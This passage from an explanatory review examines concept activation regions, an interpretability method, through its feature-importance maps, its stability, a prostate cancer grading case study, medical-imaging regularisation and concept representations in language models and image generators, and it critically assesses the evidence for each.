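This benchmark also treats the presence of an attribute as the right answer. Bai and colleagues tried a joint version of CG, which estimates the effect of each concept with the others held fixed. This is arguably closer to what people mean by an effect, but it found only 31 per cent of the attributes, compared with about 27 per cent for a random ranking. They take this as a reason to handle concepts one at a time, which fits human labels better. The result could equally mean that the benchmark rewards association more than influence, so the artificial problem is better evidence that CG measures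 sensitivity.

The objection about flexible classifiers applies more strongly to CG, because fine-tuning several layers on concept labels gives the concept model ample capacity to learn the concept on its own.

### Which parts of an input matter for a concept

A region can also show which pixels or time steps make an input look like an example of a concept. Feature importance methods usually explain the output for a class, but Crabbé and van der Schaar apply them to the concept density ρ(g(x)). If the concept is stripes, the resulting map shows which pixels move a picture towards the striped examples. The calculation leaves out l, so the map doesn't show whether stripes affect the output.

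The SVC itself is unsuitable for this because its output is either 0 or 1. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero except at the boundary, where it does not exist.

*Concept Activation Regions* first tried a density built only from the support vectors, which would have taken less computation, but the importance scores often vanished. This probably happened because the Gaussian kernel falls so quickly with distance. With γ = 1, a point 3 units away has a kernel score of about 0.0001, and a point 5 units away about 10⁻¹¹. Support vectors mostly lie near the boundary, so an input deep inside the region can be far from all of them, and both the density and its gradient are then almost zero. Using every concept example makes it more likely that at least one is close, but it takes more computation, so the paper limits the sets to 250 examples each.

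Their experiments use Integrated Gradients, a method that compares the input x with a baseline x̄ that should contain no information. The baseline is a black image for digits, a flat line for heartbeats and a blurred copy of the photograph for birds. The importance of feature i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂ρ/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x̄ to x).

These scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in density:

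Σᵢ aᵢ = ρ(g(x)) − ρ(g(x̄)).

If the density is 0.4 for a picture and −0.1 for its baseline, the pixel scores add up to 0.5. A pixel's score is positive if it raises the density and negative if it lowers it. Completeness guarantees the total, but not that the method has divided it correctly among the pixels. A different baseline would give different scores.

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked whether the maps for concepts differ from the ordinary maps for the output, as they should. They did, with correlations below 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets, but random scores would also pass this check. They also checked whether the maps for two concepts are correlated only if people would identify both concepts from similar features. The correlation was 0.71 for loop and curvature, and −0.86 for striped and solid backs.

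The paper describes most of the other correlations as weak or absent, but in the published figures for the digits, every pair of concepts has a correlation of at least 0.4 in absolute value. The digits 1, 4 and 7 are labelled as having a vertical line and no curvature, and the other seven as having curvature and no vertical line. The positives for one concept are the negatives for the other, so the two densities should be mirror images and their maps should have a correlation of −1.

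The measured value is −0.62. The two densities differ only in their sampled examples and separately tuned kernel widths, which probably account for the shortfall. With so much noise, the 0.71 between loop and curvature is hard to interpret. Some of the bird maps were also imprecise. A map for breast colour could highlight pixels outside the bird's breast.

### Stability and altered images

TCAR scores also depend on which examples are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau refitted regions with different random negatives for concepts such as "striped" in a ResNet-50. In one middle layer, the variance of the TCAR score was about 0.19/N, where N is the number of negatives. For TCAV it was about 0.04/N + 0.0013, which levels off near 0.0013 as N grows. With 10 negatives, the standard deviation was therefore about 0.14 for TCAR and 0.07 for TCAV, but with 300 it was about 0.025 and 0.04. TCAR became more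 stable than TCAV at roughly 115 negatives, but fitting time grows with the square of N for regions and in proportion to N for vectors.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also altered MNIST test images by less than 0.1 per pixel, choosing the changes that shifted the network's output the most. The correlation between TCAR scores and the true shares was 0.99 without altered images, 0.97 when half the images were altered and 0.90 when all were. Because the changes targeted the output, the result does not show how the scores would change if someone altered images to move them into or out of a region. The correlation also does not measure errors that are spread evenly across classes, and the altered images may have caused many of those.

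The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and placed it on a random scene. The correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, still well above the 0.52 that TCAV reached on the original photographs. The regions may still reflect some information from the background, but most of the association between species and attributes remains without the original backgrounds.

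## What the method has been used for

The tests so far have mainly checked the method itself, since the researchers already knew which digits have loops and which birds have yellow wings. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tried using regions to check a network, with prostate cancer grading as their example. They argue that a scientific model should agree with established knowledge as well as predict new data, and that regions can test this agreement.

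### Did the network rediscover the grades?

The study used records of 171,942 American men diagnosed with non-metastatic prostate cancer between 2000 and 2016. A network with two hidden layers learned to predict whether a patient died of the cancer. Its inputs were the patient's age, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in his blood, the clinical stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which a pathologist gives to the most common and second most common growth patterns in the tissue.

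Doctors combine the two Gleason scores into a grade that indicates how likely the cancer is to spread:

| Grade | Primary and secondary Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of 6 or less |
| 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 4 and 3 |
| 4 | Sum of 8 |
| 5 | Sum of 9 or more |

The network was never given the grade itself. Crabbé and van der Schaar treated each grade as a concept and fitted a support vector classifier to the last hidden layer, using 250 patients with the grade and 250 without it. The five classifiers were 90 to 100 per cent accurate on new patients. The TCAR scores associated higher grades with death, and the Gleason scores were the most important features overall. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the grades on its own.

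The evidence for this is weak, because the grade is a fixed function of two Gleason scores that the network received. A classifier could recover the grade because those scores are still readable in the last hidden layer.

Even in the raw inputs, a flat boundary may be enough to separate each of grades 1, 2, 3 and 5 from the rest. Suppose each possible score has its own input, which is 1 if the patient has that score and 0 otherwise. (The network has 21 inputs, which fits this encoding, although the paper doesn't specify how the Gleason scores are encoded.) A flat boundary then amounts to assigning points to each primary and secondary score and testing whether the patient's total passes a threshold. Giving one point for a primary 3 and one for a secondary 4, with a threshold of 1.5, identifies grade 2 exactly. Grade 3 works the same way, and grades 1 and 5 depend only on the sum of the scores.

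Grade 4 is harder because it includes the pairs (4, 4) and (3, 5) but excludes (3, 4) and (4, 5). Together, the two included pairs contain a primary 3, a primary 4, a secondary 4 and a secondary 5, and so do the two excluded pairs. Their combined points are therefore equal, so, as with the four animals, the included pairs cannot both be above a threshold that the excluded pairs are both below. But a boundary that picked out only (4, 4) would still do well if most grade 4 patients had those scores, so a linear classifier fitted to the raw inputs could plausibly match the reported accuracies.

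Crabbé and van der Schaar do not report such a control, or one with an untrained network. An untrained network might also do well, because its first layer would map the 21 inputs to 400 randomly weighted units and probably preserve most of the information about the Gleason scores.

A made-up grading system would be another useful control, as random labels would be for the digits. Scores from 3 to 5 give only nine pairs, and if the 100-unit last hidden layer separates them, a flat boundary can probably pick out almost any group of pairs. The network would show stronger evidence of having rediscovered the real system if it placed patients with (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 3) close together, because the real system gives those patients the same grade.

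The other two findings are weak evidence that the network uses grades to predict death. The TCAR score is computed without the network's output, so if the regions are accurate, it would link high grades with death whenever the patients' records do. And any accurate classifier of grades has to rely on the Gleason scores, however the network predicts death.

The study also doesn't show a need for curved regions. Its classifiers used a linear kernel, so ordinary CAV classifiers could have done the same job.

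Running the missing controls would take little programming. The function in Crabbé's public code that fits a region takes a plain array of latent points and their concept labels, so a user could pass it the raw inputs or the activations of an untrained network instead. The code also has scripts for the digits, heartbeats, birds and prostate data, although users must obtain the patient records themselves.

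### Concepts that nobody labelled

Concept activation regions need a person to choose the concepts, but they can also help interpret concepts that other methods find without human labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this with a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts and computes its output as a sum of each concept's activation times its relevance. On the handwritten digits, they correlated the relevance of the network's five concepts with the densities of four human concepts, and matched three of the five to vertical lines (correlation 0.71), horizontal lines (0.71) and loops (0.57). The match with loops is doubtful, since the concept matched to loops had a stronger negative correlation with horizontal lines (−0.63).

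Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, looked for concepts in the latent space using agglomerative clustering, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. They applied it to each layer of a three-layer digit classifier, then fitted one set of CARs to the clusters and another to four human concepts. The CARs for the clusters were more accurate, and the accuracy of both sets rose in layers closer to the output.

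According to Bíla and Farkaš, the difference arises because points in a cluster lie close together by construction, whereas a concept's examples may be scattered. The result was therefore largely predictable, since a radial kernel also measures closeness, but it is still a useful reference point. If a region can pick out clusters in a layer with 98 per cent accuracy but loops with only 85, for example, the difference gives a rough idea of how much the scattering of loops lowers accuracy. The accuracy on clusters does not show what the clusters mean, so a person would still have to look at their members and name them.

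### Using regions to train a network

Crabbé and van der Schaar also suggested using concept sets during training, with a loss that pulls the positives together and away from the negatives. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, tried a related idea. They wanted to change the network rather than explain it, by steering training towards features that doctors consider relevant. Medical image classifiers often rely on accidental cues, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, and fail when those cues are missing.

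They added a second term to the usual classification loss. For concepts represented by vectors, one version penalises a latent point for lying at a wide angle to the space that the vectors span. A CAR has no single vector, so it needs another version, based on the distance d between the latent point and the region's boundary. The penalty decays exponentially with distance, as

exp(−d/c),

where c sets the rate of decay. With c = 1, the penalty is 1 on the boundary, about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.05 at a distance of 3. Training therefore pushes each image away from the boundary, further into the side where it already lies. This has the advantage that nobody needs to label the main training images for the concept. The drawback is that an image on the wrong side gets pushed further in the wrong direction.

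The concept sets came from a small collection of annotated images. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, Corbetta and colleagues made positives by pasting patches containing tiny bulges in blood vessels onto healthy retinal images. They made negatives the same way, using healthy patches. The two sets differed in little except the lesion, which makes it harder for a classifier to learn the concept's usual surroundings instead of the concept.

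The team compared CARs with three kinds of vector: plain CAVs, differences between averages, and vectors fitted to how strongly each image shows the concept. In a toy test, networks were trained on pictures in which every square had diagonal stripes, then had to detect squares in pictures without stripes. Concept losses improved accuracy in every version of this task, but losses based on boundary distance helped slightly less than those based on angle, and their relative benefit shrank as the tasks became more complex.

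For the clinical test, the researchers added artificial markers to the retinal images. The markers matched the diagnosis during training, and the researchers then swapped them in the test images. Choosing the loss settings on images with the original markers helped little, because it favored networks that used the markers. Settings taken from the toy test worked much better.

The gain varied between networks. When the markers matched the diagnosis throughout training, the concept loss raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on swapped images from 15 to 31 per cent, averaged over the two diagnoses. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the network's predictions still depended on the markers. Inception-v3 improved from 18 to 49 per cent on swapped images but fell from 80 to 66 per cent on images without markers. The accuracy of a much larger ResNet-152 barely changed, and none of the differences for individual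 networks was statistically significant. On five other collections of retinal images, a network trained without artificial markers improved only from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent on average.

Plain CAVs gave the most reliable gains in the clinical test, ahead of CARs and the other vectors. Corbetta and colleagues suggest that a direction that separates examples with a concept from those without it guides training better than one that describes what the examples have in common. This could explain why plain CAVs did better than differences between averages, but not why they did better than CARs, because a CAR's support vector classifier is also trained to separate the two sets.

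The kernel may explain this. With a Gaussian kernel, gradients nearly vanish far from the concept examples, as they did for feature importance, so the loss could hardly move a point there. The researchers got their best results when they computed the concept representations only once, at the start, so latent points could drift away from the original examples as training changed the network. A linear classifier's output, by contrast, changes at the same rate however far a point drifts. The CARs also had only 128 examples per set, fewer than the 200 or so at which accuracy levelled off on the digits.

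### Language models and image generators

In their only experiment with text, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then fitted a region for the concept "positive adjective" to 90 sentences that contained one and 90 that did not. The region was 87 per cent accurate on 60 new sentences, but all the sentences without a positive adjective came from a collection of poems, so the accuracy may partly reflect differences between poetry and other text. They left large language models to future work.

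Researchers have since studied whether one direction is enough to represent a concept in language models, which is the question behind CARs. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts with many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week, in four language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It compared single directions with flat subspaces, which can have several directions, and in one case with a curve, but it did not test CARs.

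The benchmark tests whether a concept's representation can change the model's output. For the concept of animals, it collects the model's latent points just before words such as "lion" and fits a representation, such as a subspace, to them. It then draws random points from the subspace and mixes each one into the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated prompt. A second language model judges whether the answers mention animals, are fluent and follow the prompt. It also lists the animals so that the benchmark can measure their variety. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

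In the smallest model, the better of two single-direction methods scored 1.04, while the flat subspaces fitted to the concept examples scored 1.54 to 1.59. This gap does not by itself show that the concepts need several directions, because the subspaces passed through the average of the concept's latent points, whereas the single directions started from the origin. When Appapogu and colleagues drew points evenly in all directions around that average, the score was 1.39. Increasing the number of directions in a subspace from 1 to 16 also made little difference.

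Much of the gain therefore came from knowing where the concept lies. A CAV loses this information because it keeps the boundary's normal w but not its position b. A region keeps it, so the result gives some indirect support for using regions. In the other three models, drawing points evenly around the average worked much worse, so the directions mattered there too. For yes-or-no concepts such as refusing a request, one direction is often enough to steer a model.

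There is less evidence for curved representations. Language models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line across the circle can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. In the largest model, a curve through the seven days scored 1.93, compared with 1.84 for the best flat subspace. Two other models have published scores for the curve. It did about as well as the flat subspace in one (1.73 and 1.72) and worse in the other (1.71 and 1.81). The curve method needs values with a natural order, so the researchers could not apply it to animals or countries.

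The term "concept activation region" has a different meaning in work on image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, use it for the set of activations produced by prompts whose images show a concept, and they do not fit a kernel classifier. They study how much two concepts overlap, because developers sometimes want to remove one concept from a generator without damaging others.

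CARs offer a measure of overlap too. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a TCAR score between two concepts as

(examples inside both regions) / (examples inside at least one region).

Five of the seven digits with curvature also have a loop, and no other digits do. If the regions were perfect and each digit appeared equally often, the score would therefore be 5/7, or about 0.71. Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of a concept's activations that lie within a set distance of an activation from a related concept. This share was 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles in a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

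Across the first five concepts tested, greater overlap always went with greater damage from an aggressive erasure method. After the method erased castles, the generator's success at drawing related concepts fell to 32 per cent of its original level, compared with 2 per cent after it erased dogs. However, four of the five concepts were animals, and the trend was weaker with five more varied concepts.
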